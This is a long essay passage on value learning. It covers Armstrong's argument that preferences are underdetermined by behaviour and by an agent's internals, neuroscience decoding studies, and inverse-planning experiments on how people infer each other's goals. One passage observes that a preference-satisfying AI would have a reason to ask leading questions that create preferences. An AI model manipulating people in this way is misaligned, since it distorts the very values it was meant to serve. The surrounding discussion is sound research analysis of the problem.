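That argument relies on the agent being fairly competent. Armstrong's example of an incompetent agent comes from Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which words on the table it refers to. Bob has one word left to signal, and the remaining words are "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice". He gives the clue "Aquatic". Alice's algorithm contains a word map, her model of how closely Bob associates different words, and it picks the remaining word nearest to "Aquatic" on that map.

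Bob means "Dolphin", but Alice's map of his associations is wrong and puts New York, a coastal city, nearest. She also learns backwards, so each round moves her map further from Bob's real associations. She could be trying to win with a terrible model of her teammate, or she could be trying to lose. Looking at how h₂ learned would have helped to interpret h₂, but the same test is misleading for Alice's map. Armstrong admits that "negative word map" would seem a better name for this component. An Alice who never picks the right word over many rounds must also have some information about Bob, because a player with no idea what he meant would pick it about a quarter of the time.

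His solution is to look at the rest of her algorithm. Suppose the word map belongs to a much larger routine that becomes active whenever Alice sees Bob and that she uses whenever she thinks about what he will do. Suppose also that the component clearly works as a word map in other contexts. Then the routine is a model of Bob with one bad part, and Alice is trying to win but failing.

This is a sensible way to read a program, but someone still has to judge when a component's role is clear enough. The example also bears on the proposal to extract interpretive assumptions, because Alice's would be in her routine for predicting Bob. To extract them, an AI would have to recognise from the routine's connections to everything else in her head that it is a model of Bob, even where it gets him wrong.

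### What the wiring leaves open

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent:

- *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy.
- *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm, including its modules and how they pass information to each other.
- *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that state what the modules do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

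A commenter compared white-box knowledge to having a robot's source code with every name replaced by random letters. Complete access at one level gives complete knowledge of that level, so the difficulty is getting from one level to the next.

Many different algorithms can produce the same policy, so an observer can't infer an agent's internal algorithm (the white box) from its behavior alone (the black box). Armstrong thinks that a preference for simple algorithms works very well at this step. But it fails at the next step, which is to identify the beliefs and preferences within the algorithm. In a diagram where observations feed into two modules, and both feed into a third that selects actions, the first two modules occupy matching positions. Without labels, the wiring doesn't show which one holds the beliefs and which the preferences. An observer could swap the labels, or give one of the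 modules an arbitrary name, and the diagram would be just as accurate.

The observer could also move the boundaries between modules. If the action selector expands to contain nearly the whole agent, the "beliefs" and "preferences" modules only pass information along, which gives the indifferent planner again. This diagram is simpler than the sensible one because nobody has to specify where one module ends and the next begins. Expanding the preferences module instead gives the greedy and anti-greedy planners.

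Armstrong proposes defining the labels more fully. Preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a module that changes with every new observation is probably not the preferences. For humans, he would add that sudden changes in preference tend to accompany personal crises and that particular behaviours show a bias. Each addition rules out some of the possible labellings. People have to supply these assumptions explicitly, because observation can provide at most white-box knowledge.

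These additions are interpretive assumptions of the kind Armstrong proposed to extract in 2018, and an observer now needs them, among other things, to interpret an agent's internal workings. The bootstrapping objection therefore still applies when the observer studies mechanism instead of behaviour, though in a weaker form. A few crude assumptions might be enough to locate the main modules, and studying those modules could then yield better assumptions. Armstrong does not know whether a few would be enough. He also describes an informal equivalence, in which preferences, theory of mind and the other elements are either all easy to deduce or all hard. If so, extracting the assumptions is no easier than learning values, which is the critic's mildest claim.

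Ordinary people skip the middle level. They see each other's behaviour and use their theory of mind to assign labels, without seeing the internal wiring. For example, they judge that a speaker who freezes on stage is probably afraid.

### Preferences might not be a component

Armstrong's diagrams assume that preferences are somewhere in the agent. The commenter who imagined the robot's source code doubted this. The algorithm might have parameters a, b, c and d, with

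preferences = f(a, b, c, d),

where f is not part of the algorithm and only onlookers compute it. Someone's preference for quiet, for example, might be a fact about how their memory, attention and tiredness interact. No variable in their head would stand for it. The reply was that f would then be a labelled model in the onlookers' heads, and that preferences are indeed a way in which people interpret robots and one another.

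If the commenter is right, searching Alice's brain for her preferences is a mistake, but the original proposal becomes more attractive, because the missing function f is in the people who interpret her and an AI would have to get it from them. But those people may not have a separate component for f either. If they interpret Alice by simulating her, f is spread through the same machinery they use to make their own decisions.

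Another commenter was more optimistic that preferences form a natural module, and gave the example of a hockey game in which the teams switch sides at the start of the second period. Describing what happens next is much easier if the description of each team separates its aims from its skills, because then only one item has to change. The commenter argued that an AI should find this separation as useful as people do. Armstrong answered that the division that best simplifies a description is unlikely to be the one that best isolates preferences, but agreed that the question deserved empirical work. The example also illustrates Armstrong's difficulty with labels, because the item that changes could be the team's preference for a particular net or its belief about which net belongs to the opponents. Most people would say that the players still want to score against the other team and have updated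 a belief.

### Finding partial preferences in people

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda applies these ideas to humans. It looks for partial preferences, such as "I wish I was rich" or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each compares two situations that differ in only one respect, using a mental model that leaves out most of the world. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that people tend to have strong opinions about how to combine such preferences. He considered finding the mental models more important, because they define the pieces that have to be combined.

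People have few of these models in mind at any moment, so somebody has to ask questions to bring them out. But a question can create a preference, and an AI tasked with satisfying the preferences it found would also have a reason to ask leading questions. The agenda therefore relies on *one-step hypotheticals*, questions that leave a person close to their normal state of mind and produce a single judgement. A question that sets off a long chain of reasoning would mix several preferences together.

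The AI must then work out what the judgement is about. If someone thinks "I wish I was rich", something in their brain stands for "I" and something else for "rich". Armstrong would treat an internal variable as representing a fact about the outside world if an observer can predict that fact from the variable's state. He applied the same reasoning to h₁, and he warns that it can fail, because an observer who is free to define complicated enough variables can find one that matches almost anything. The AI also has to record how strong each preference is, and it gives less weight to judgements about very unfamiliar situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious.

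One reader said he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. He did not see how standard machine learning could extend his preference to such cases. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, and assigned the problem to the step of working out what mental symbols mean.

Much of the plan depends on that step. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* suggests that much of the difficulty is hidden in eliciting the partial preferences and the models behind them. It argues that an AI trained only to predict people will tend to describe them in more physical detail than people use themselves. Someone who wants to stay healthy, for example, is not thinking about particular organs or cells. With present medicine, the two descriptions may lead to the same treatment, but that person might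 be glad to become a cyborg, which a plan to preserve the organs would rule out. A commenter replied that human brains also differ in how they encode the world, yet travellers learn the values of people in foreign countries.

### Sotala's objection

Armstrong argued in the Future of Life Institute interview that when people knowingly lie, what they say differs from what they are modelling internally. This is a good reason to trust the internal model over the statement, but it doesn't help when the person's motives don't show up in the model either.

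Kaj Sotala objected to Armstrong's agenda using a metaphor from Sarah Constantin. In a role-playing game, a player creates a character and acts through it. In a person, the character is everything they consciously experience, including their opinions and sense of self. The player is the underlying learning process, which keeps changing the character to suit its purposes. Sotala thought the agenda worked only at the level of the character, even when it dealt with meta-preferences. For example, someone may want to be more generous because the learning process has found that generous people are admired.

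Sotala and Armstrong interpreted the same survey differently. In 1950, 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be able to do the same in the Soviet Union. When the question about American journalists came first, 90% supported them and 73% supported the communist journalists. Armstrong concluded that people's values on the subject were underdetermined. Sotala thought that people's deeper values had stayed the same, and that the order of the questions had changed how they chose to pursue them.

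He illustrated the danger with a deliberately silly example. A man feels unsafe, and part of his brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. He sincerely believes the world should contain as much cheesecake as possible. An AI reads this value correctly and fills the world with cheesecake, but he still doesn't feel safe.

The agenda has a partial answer. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI should record happiness and respect as the preferences, and discourage the relationship if the expectation is false. It could treat a desire for cheesecake the same way if it found the prediction that cheesecake brings safety. A commenter thought such predictions are usually in the same part of the brain as conscious thought and that questions will elicit them. The agenda also allows for subconscious partial preferences,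 though Armstrong found them trickier to handle when the person doesn't endorse them.

Sotala was unsure what should replace the character's values. The player may have no values of its own, only a stream of rewards and some rules for learning from them. Another commenter answered that choosing between the levels is itself a normative assumption, and that as a character he didn't particularly care what the player wanted. Even the poker algorithm requires this choice. If some learning process gave Alice the > sign because winning money had once made her feel secure, the code that plays the hand doesn't show whether she wants money or security, so someone has to decide which process to label.

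The 2018 critic's question about reflexes is similar. Armstrong counted people's attitudes towards their reflexes as values, but not the reflexes themselves. However, the same commenter suggested that simple circuits outside the cortex flag a small, dark, scuttling shape as frightening, and that the cortex learns from these flags to fear spiders and plan around them. If so, some of the better-or-worse labels in a person's mental models come from something very like a reflex, and excluding reflexes doesn't clearly separate them from values.

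### What neuroscience can read

Armstrong told the critic that neuroscience already had some findings about the judgements in people's internal models. The critic asked which findings would even define what it means for a brain to contain a given set of proto-preferences, and predicted that most neuroscientists and cognitive scientists would say they could not find such models then or within ten years. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong was still fairly sure that neuroscience could establish, for example, that people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias. But he conceded that he had been a bit glib, and that for the moment neuroscience was at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the possible methods.

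Eight of the critic's ten years have passed, and researchers know roughly where in the brain to look. The meta-analysis *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing* found that thinking about other people's beliefs consistently involves the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and areas around the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain. The cluster around the left junction, to which 26 experiments contributed, has a volume of nearly 13 cubic centimetres, which is far too coarse to show what anyone believes.

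Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, worked on a much finer scale. They recorded individual neurons in patients having brain surgery for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease (Massachusetts General Hospital, 2021). In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, they found neurons that seem to represent what another person believes. The senior author, Ziv Williams, said in the McGovern Institute's *Neuroscientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans* (2021) that even within a small area, individual neurons do very different things, and not all of them are involved in social reasoning. An observer would therefore need to know which neurons to read as well as how to read them.

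To establish that a neuron tracks a belief, the experimenters had to know which belief the patient was considering, which they did because they had designed the task. The neurons also track beliefs, whereas Armstrong needs the labels of better and worse as well.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026), which studied people playing repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. In these games, it helps to work out how far ahead the opponent is thinking. Suppose Sally has just played paper against Anne. If Sally tends to repeat herself, Anne should play scissors. If Sally expects that, she will switch to rock, which beats scissors. A good player keeps revising her estimate of how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking.

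Nobody can observe this estimate, so Buergi and colleagues built a computer model called CHASE to infer it from the player's moves. CHASE explained the choices of 553 participants better than rival models did. Fifty people then played in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They were told they were playing other people online, but their opponents were programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead.

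The researchers trained a decoder to predict from brain activity how much a player's estimate of the opponent was changing, and tested it each time on someone left out of the training. Within each person, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the changes that CHASE had calculated. Without retraining, it reached 0.67 in a new and more varied group of 47 people. When the decoder could use only brain regions associated with social reasoning, its correlation in the original group fell to 0.65.

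Decoding how many steps ahead the players themselves were reasoning was much less successful. The decoder was right 39% of the time from brain activity while they chose a move and 43% from activity while they saw the result, compared with 33% for guessing. Correlations and percentages aren't directly comparable, but it seems to be easier to detect that someone is changing their mind about an opponent than to read how they are thinking. Armstrong's plan requires reading how people are thinking, for thoughts much more varied than three possible moves.

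### Who supplied the labels

The decoder learned to reproduce the output of CHASE, which CHASE calculates from the player's moves. The calculation relies on the assumption that players choose the move most likely to win, apart from some noise. Without that assumption, the moves are as ambiguous as Alice's call at poker. If Anne wants to win and expects Sally to repeat paper, she should play scissors. If she wants to lose and expects Sally to play rock, she should also play scissors. CHASE would treat her as trying to win in both cases, so it would be wrong about what she thinks of Sally in the second. (Buergi and colleagues don't consider a player who wants to lose.) The assumption is reasonable for volunteers in an experiment, but it came from the researchers rather than the brain data.

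The same is true of the evidence about value. Buergi and colleagues used CHASE to calculate how much reward a player expected from each chosen move. When the expected reward was higher, so was activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region earlier research had linked to the value people place on things. The second group showed the same relationship, though the groups' brain-wide activity patterns matched less closely for value (a correlation of 0.42) than for changes in belief (0.72).

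Brain data could still add something. Suppose that for one player, activity in this region fell whenever CHASE predicted that she would be pleased. An observer might suspect that she wanted to lose, which her moves alone would not have revealed. The inference works only if the activity means the same in her as in other people, which is the assumption Lewis made about his defective calculator. Researchers could only have learned what the activity means from people whose wants they thought they already knew. Brain recordings may therefore extend ordinary judgements about motives to unusual people, but they don't replace those judgements.

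CHASE is also a small example of what Armstrong proposed. For each participant, it estimates the maximum number of steps they can reason through and how readily they revise their view of an opponent. These parameters describe how the participant interprets the opponent, and CHASE estimates them from moves in the game, without a brain scanner. However, they concern only how well the opponent plans, and the rules of the game already determine what the opponent wants.

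### Whose model is it?

The critic had also worried that when one person models another, an AI might mistake the wishes in that model for the modeller's own. People need to keep the two apart, since they often know things that others don't. In *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex*, Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (2021) used fMRI to study this, varying which information was shared and which only the participant had. The medial frontal cortex appeared to be important for using private information flexibly. A brain may therefore contain signs of whose knowledge is whose, which is encouraging for attempts to separate Alice's own wishes from her model of Bob's.

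But Kolling and colleagues controlled who knew what, so they could tell which predictions should exclude the private information. In *Hierarchical systems in the default mode network* (2026), the participants helped label the data. Twenty-eight volunteers reasoned about their own mental states or someone else's in separate conditions. In one condition, they attended to their breathing for five minutes and pressed a button whenever they noticed their mind had wandered. The researchers treated the three seconds before each press as the time when a volunteer was examining their own mind. An AI trying to find Alice's values while she played poker with Bob would have no separate conditions or button presses to show when she switched from thinking about what he wanted to thinking about what she wanted.

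## Experiments on how people infer each other's values

Armstrong's proposal works only if people interpret one another with much the same assumptions and researchers can find out what those assumptions are. Psychologists have tested the second condition far more directly than the first. In most of their experiments, volunteers watch a simple figure move around a screen, then say what it wants. The researchers then look for a set of assumptions that would lead an ideal reasoner to the same answers.

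### Inverse planning

The usual model of such an observer is *inverse planning*. The observer assumes that an agent acts more or less efficiently to get what it wants, and works back from the actions to the goal using Bayes' rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the rule as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

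The last term is how likely the goal seemed before the agent did anything. The middle term, which the observer gets from a planner, is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The symbol ∝ means that the observer scales the results so the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The planner in this model makes random errors. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where actions with lower expected cost have higher value. If β is large, the planner nearly always takes the best action, and if β is 0, it acts at random.

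Suppose a woman leaves her office and turns left. Turning left is a minute quicker if she is going to the bakery, and turning right is a minute quicker if she is going to the bank. Before she turned, the observer thought the bank was four times as likely. With β = 2, she would turn left 88% of the time on her way to the bakery and 12% of the time on her way to the bank. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 for the bakery and 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 for the bank, so the bakery is now about 65% likely. Other values of β lead to other conclusions from the same turn:

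| β | Turns left if she wants the bakery | Turns left if she wants the bank | Probability that she wants the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 65% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| −2 | 12% | 88% | 3% |

An observer with a negative β thinks the woman tends to take the slower route to wherever she wants to go. This is a mild version of the anti-rational planner, and her turn doesn't rule it out. The number β is therefore an interpretive parameter in Armstrong's sense, and the experiments estimate it from what observers say.

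### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues told 16 people from MIT's pool of volunteers that they would be watching members of an intelligent alien species. Each of the 99 animations showed an alien, drawn as a small circle, moving through a room with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The room had a wall in the middle, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each of the three was to be the alien's goal.

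The volunteers paid attention to what the alien could have done instead. If it walked around a solid wall, they considered A and B about equally likely. If the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, and the alien walked around anyway, they considered B much less likely.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw an alien make one or more journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. The researchers compared the average ratings with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

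| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goals that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with possible stops on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths had an obvious destination. It failed when the latest step was ambiguous but the whole path was not. For example, after an alien had walked around a wall with a gap, people rated destination A almost twice as likely as B, but under the rule they were nearly equally likely.

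No single model was best throughout. People allowed for changes of mind when judging a past goal, and for planned stops when predicting a route. The best value of β also fell from 2.0 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second, so people treated the aliens as more erratic. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second experiment's instructions may have contributed, because they added that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". If so, a single sentence can change an interpretive parameter a lot, and an AI that extracted one value of β from these volunteers would have only the value for that task and those instructions.

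### Beliefs and desires at the food trucks

The aliens could see the whole room, so the observers didn't have to consider false beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues removed that simplification in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, finds a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which hadn't come that day.

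Their model infers beliefs and desires together, as an observer of Alice's poker hand would have to. Across 73 scenarios, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the average desire ratings of 16 participants and 0.78 with their belief ratings. In a version with no penalty for walking, the correlations fell to 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs, so much of the model's accuracy depends on the assumption of efficiency. However, a set of rules based only on the student's movements, with weights fitted to people's answers, predicted the belief ratings almost as well (0.77), though it predicted the desire ratings much less well (0.62).

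In a second experiment, the researchers told 176 people which foods the agent preferred and asked them to work out from its path where three food carts were. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91. Once people knew what somebody wanted, they could use that person's behaviour to learn about the world.

The researchers created 78 scenarios for the main experiment but left out five that didn't fit a rational agent. That is reasonable in a test of a model of rational agents, but value learning most needs data on how people interpret behaviour that doesn't look rational.

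### Observers who allow for mistakes

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that can make three kinds of mistake. It can confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or do something it didn't intend.

In one experiment, observers watched animations of a figure in a maze trying to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors that needed single-use keys. In one animation, the figure opened a door on the way to the red gem without first collecting the other keys, and locked itself out. Observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the door, though they could see it would never reach it. The standard model, which allows only for random noise, shifted its estimate of the figure's goal towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. This is the same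 error as concluding that the chess player wanted to lose her queen.

In the other experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people guessed that the intended word was "pear". The standard model rated words like "reap" as more likely, which take fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full model's correlation with average human judgements was 0.87 in the maze experiment (18 participants) and 0.86 in the blocks experiment (27 participants). The standard model did slightly better when the only mistakes were accidental moves. The full model's advantage came from errors that random noise can't describe, such as running out of keys or misspelling a word.

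The researchers also asked whether the agent had made a mistake in either of the last two animations each participant saw. Nobody reported a mistake that hadn't happened. When the agent had made a mistake, people noticed it 81% of the time in the maze and 70% with the blocks, but they correctly identified accidental moves only 20% of the time. They could apparently allow for an error when judging the agent's goal without being able to say what the error was. This is evidence against asking people to list their interpretive assumptions, and for estimating them from judgements about particular cases.

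### Larger sets of goals and closer relationships

In a maze with three gems, observers know the possible goals in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models situations where observers have to think of the goals themselves. The model generates a few candidates from associations with what the agent has done so far, then checks them by inverse planning. It predicted people's guesses better than exact reasoning over hundreds of goals did, including how much the guesses varied and how early actions could mislead people. So two observers with identical assumptions may name different goals because different candidates occurred to them.

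*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extends the method to sentences. Participants rated statements about what an agent believed, and a joint model of the agent's beliefs, goals and actions matched their ratings better than simpler models did. This brings the experiments closer to Carol's remarks about Alice, although the researchers chose the sentences.

Two other projects estimate how the person acting makes decisions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers from people's actions which parts of a situation they tend to overlook, and shows that standard inverse reinforcement learning can fail when attention is limited. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for situations that would best reveal the limits on someone's planning. Both try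 to build a mistake model without using other people's opinions, so they would bypass the extraction Armstrong proposed. His theorem still applies to them. A driver who brakes late may have overlooked a cyclist or may not care about cyclists, and an observer can't tell which from the braking alone.

The most ambitious successor deals with relationships. If two people eat from the same burrito, observers infer that they are probably close, unless sharing was the only way for both to eat. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add this to the planner by giving an action a social cost as well as a physical one:

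cost = effort + discomfort, with discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ.

Here I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and risk is how vulnerable the action would make people to each other. γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. Suppose biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4 and γ is 1. Close friends with I = 0.9 feel a discomfort of 0.4, while colleagues with I = 0.1 feel 3.6. If fetching a knife takes an effort of 1, the friends will bite from the same burrito and the colleagues will fetch the knife.

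Chen and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,554 participants, who read short stories and judged what a pair of people wanted, what their surroundings were like or how close their relationship was. They report that the model captures these judgements. A language model supplied the actions the pair might have taken instead and scored those actions for effort and risk, so the researchers didn't have to list them by hand. They did write in the rule that intimacy reduces discomfort, which they regard as knowledge that everybody shares. The experiments estimate the shape of this rule but don't test whether everybody shares it.

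### How far people agree

A close match between a model and people's average judgment is weak evidence that individuals agree. If half of the observers are certain that Alice wants money and the other half are certain that she wants to lose, the average is 50% for each, and a model that predicts 50% fits perfectly even though no observer believes it. The correlations in the maze and food-truck experiments are with averages, so they can't by themselves establish Armstrong's claim that people share assumptions.

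How researchers choose participants can also make people look more alike. Alanqary and colleagues awarded points according to how much probability a participant gave to the intended goal. They excluded two of their 20 maze participants and five of their 32 block participants for failing comprehension questions or scoring too few points. This removes people who click at random, but it would also remove an attentive person who interpreted the figure in an unusual way.

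Evidence from children suggests that at least the assumption of efficiency is common. According to research that Baker and colleagues review, infants of six to 12 months expect even moving shapes to take an efficient route to a goal, and to find a new one if the surroundings change. Liu and Spelke (2016) say that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan to get as much of what they want as they can. Because this tendency appears so early, most humans may well share it, though it could still develop differently in different places.

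The experiments on adults don't help much in showing whether people from different cultures interpret behaviour the same way. The maze and food-truck volunteers came from MIT or were US residents recruited online, and Alanqary and colleagues also recruited in the United States. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explain behaviour differently, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Both groups might agree that a person walking towards a food truck wants lunch, but disagree about whether someone who breaks a promise is selfish or under pressure from their family. A value learner would need to interpret many cases like the broken promise.

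### How far people are right

Observers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers need a right answer against which to measure accuracy. In these experiments, the right answer is whatever the researchers had in mind when they designed the animation or story. Alanqary and colleagues could award points for the true goal only because they had chosen it. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that participants could recover an agent's desires from its emotional reactions to an outcome, but the researchers had again decided what the agent wanted. Such results show that observers can infer the goals and desires that researchers build into a scene.

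A better test would compare observers' inferences with a real person's own account of what they wanted. But that account wouldn't be an independent check if, as Armstrong suspects, people interpret themselves with the same mechanisms they use on others. Alice might sincerely deny that she wanted to lose, and a friend who correctly inferred that she did would then score badly. High agreement between observers and the people they judge would still be useful to a designer who treats people's own accounts as authoritative.

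The food-truck experiment gives some evidence about one systematic error, projecting one's own view onto somebody else. The participants could see what was behind the building before the student could. If they had attributed their own knowledge to him, their ratings of his beliefs should have matched a model in which he always knows where the trucks are. That model's correlation with their ratings was −0.02, so in this simple setting people kept their own knowledge separate from his.

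Participants may have been less careful about projecting their own tastes, but the experiment couldn't detect it. Baker and colleagues shuffled the names of the trucks between scenarios, so a participant who loved Mexican food and assumed that everybody else did would have favoured a different truck each time. Shuffling is good practice for testing the model, but it hides this kind of projection, which would matter to a value learner.

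Baker and colleagues raise another possible error. Observers may be right to expect people to plan efficiently when they walk to lunch, but may then expect the same in areas where people plan badly. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is why experiments on irrational choice are so surprising, since our intuitions "over-attribute rationality to ourselves and others". The people who failed to predict how much someone would demand for a self-chosen lottery ticket may have made this mistake. An AI that learned to interpret people as people do would make the same mistake, and would sometimes treat a person's error as a preference.

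### Anthropomorphism

People also attribute motives to things that have none, such as the wind, the weather, the stars and the stock market. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong argues that the same empathy module produces these errors and people's mostly correct judgements about each other. With a weaker module, people would see fewer motives in the weather but also miss more of each other's. He concludes that the module is a product of human evolution, not of pure logic, and that humans and aliens who met would misread each other however much information they had.

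He presents no measurements, but psychologists have long known that the effect is strong. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which adults saw intentions in moving geometric shapes even after being told not to. Their own volunteers accepted that a circle was an intelligent alien, but with little else to go on, they interpreted it as they would a person in a hurry. Because the alien was fictional, nothing in the experiment could show them that an alien might prefer a longer route.

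One commenter doubted that unfamiliar minds would be so hard to read. People learn to interpret animals once they know their habits, and traders have dealt successfully with distant civilisations whose members thought very differently. This suggests that people can adjust some of their assumptions with experience. We can't tell from these examples how far they can adjust them, because the members of those civilisations were human and animals share much of our biology.

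Another commenter compared anthropomorphism with its opposite, dehumanisation, and thought people can withdraw sympathy from someone and still understand what that person is doing. A prison guard who feels nothing for the prisoners can still tell that one of them is trying to escape. Armstrong agreed that the two errors mirror each other, but said dehumanising people also distorts judgements about their motives. Observers tend to see a hostile group as acting together, without internal disagreements, and often as explicitly evil.

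Interpretive assumptions therefore need a condition that specifies when they apply. In the maze experiments, the experimenters supplied it by telling participants that the circles were intelligent. Baker and colleagues were also working on a model that first classifies a moving thing as an intentional agent, some other animate being or an inanimate object. An AI that had extracted β without such a condition could infer goals for things that have none, such as thunderstorms.

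### What the psychologists had to assume

The researchers ran these experiments without first solving value learning. They wrote down a family of possible observers, collected ratings and picked the parameters that best fitted them. This is strong evidence against the claim that extraction is circular. But the researchers started with some assumptions, which affect the results.

They took the ratings at face value. When the woman in the earlier example turns left, an ordinary observer with β = 2 raises the probability of the bakery from 20% to 65%. An inverted observer with β = −2 starts at 80% and drops to 35%. If the inverted observer always swaps the two probabilities when reporting them, the reported figure is also 65%. The two observers would also give identical answers if the woman turned right, so we can't tell from their ratings whether β is 2 or −2. The researchers avoid this problem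 by assuming sincerity and considering only sensible values of β. Alanqary and colleagues tried six values for the noise parameter of the standard model, all positive.

They also paid participants a dollar for every 10 points to encourage accurate guesses. Payment makes it more plausible that the guesses were sincere, if participants wanted money and understood how to earn it. That condition is itself an assumption about values and competence, the kind the experiment was meant to study in observers. It is a very safe assumption, but the critic could still point out that somebody had to make it.

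The choice of model family matters just as much. In the first maze experiment, the same ratings from the same volunteers gave a best β of 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal and 2.0 for the model with changing goals. A model with fixed goals can explain a detour only as noise, so it makes observers seem to expect a lot of noise. If one of two actions is better by a single unit, β = 0.5 means observers expect an agent to choose the better one 62% of the time, and β = 2.0 means 88%. The model with changing goals fits better, which favours 2.0, but a family nobody has thought of might fit better still and give a different value.

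Some estimates are also very rough. Alanqary and colleagues tried only two values, 0.1 and 0.2, for the chance that an agent confuses its goal at a given step. These were enough to show that observers allow for confused goals, which is what they wanted to find out. An AI that had to decide whether a strange request was a slip or a real wish would need much finer estimates, for many more kinds of mistake.

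### Inferring values from other values

Even an AI with good interpretive parameters would see people act on only a small part of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, so his behaviour doesn't reveal this preference. Statistics from other people can fill some of the gaps, as when Spotify recommends a band to someone who has never heard it. He thinks such statistics will fail for very personal situations and for events that have never happened, such as new kinds of catastrophe.

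He proposes to extend inverse planning so that an AI can infer values from other values. Someone who wants to stay healthy, and believes that scorpions sting, will not want one in the bedroom. He is confident that this is true of Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met. For an outcome o that affects other outcomes x₁ to xₙ, he gives the formula

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ).

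V is the total value a person places on an outcome o, and r is the value they place on it for its own sake. Impact is how much o changes the expected value of each later outcome, according to the person's beliefs.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. The vaccine changes the expected value from −15 to −5, so its impact is 10. If she also dislikes needles, with r = −3, being vaccinated is worth 7 to her. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would not get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should reflect only the vaccine's own effect, since people who get vaccinated may also be more careful in other ways.

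He thinks researchers have missed this possibility because they represent values as a utility function, which ranks outcomes without recording why a person wants them. An AI that saw Miriam get the vaccine might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would learn nothing about her attitude to flu. Recording the reasons would also help with Sotala's example of a man who wants cheesecake because he expects it to make him feel safe.

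The proposal works best when reasoning from basic values to the means of achieving them. Reasoning from means back to basic values is subject to the familiar ambiguity. Miriam's 7 could come from her fear of flu, from an employer who requires the vaccine, or from enjoying a morning off work. De Font-Reaulx's formula is consistent with all three explanations, and an AI needs to know which other outcomes are relevant before it can choose between them.

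The formula also allows a complete reversal of values, because each equation still holds if every r and every V changes sign. A Miriam who loves flu, enjoys needles and hates being vaccinated is as consistent as the original. One correctly established value can rule this out for everything connected to it, but the AI has to get that value from a source other than the formula. De Font-Reaulx accordingly describes inferring further values from those the AI has elicited accurately. His treatment of mistakes also starts from a known value. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies, an AI that already knows he hates anchovies can infer that he thought it was tuna.

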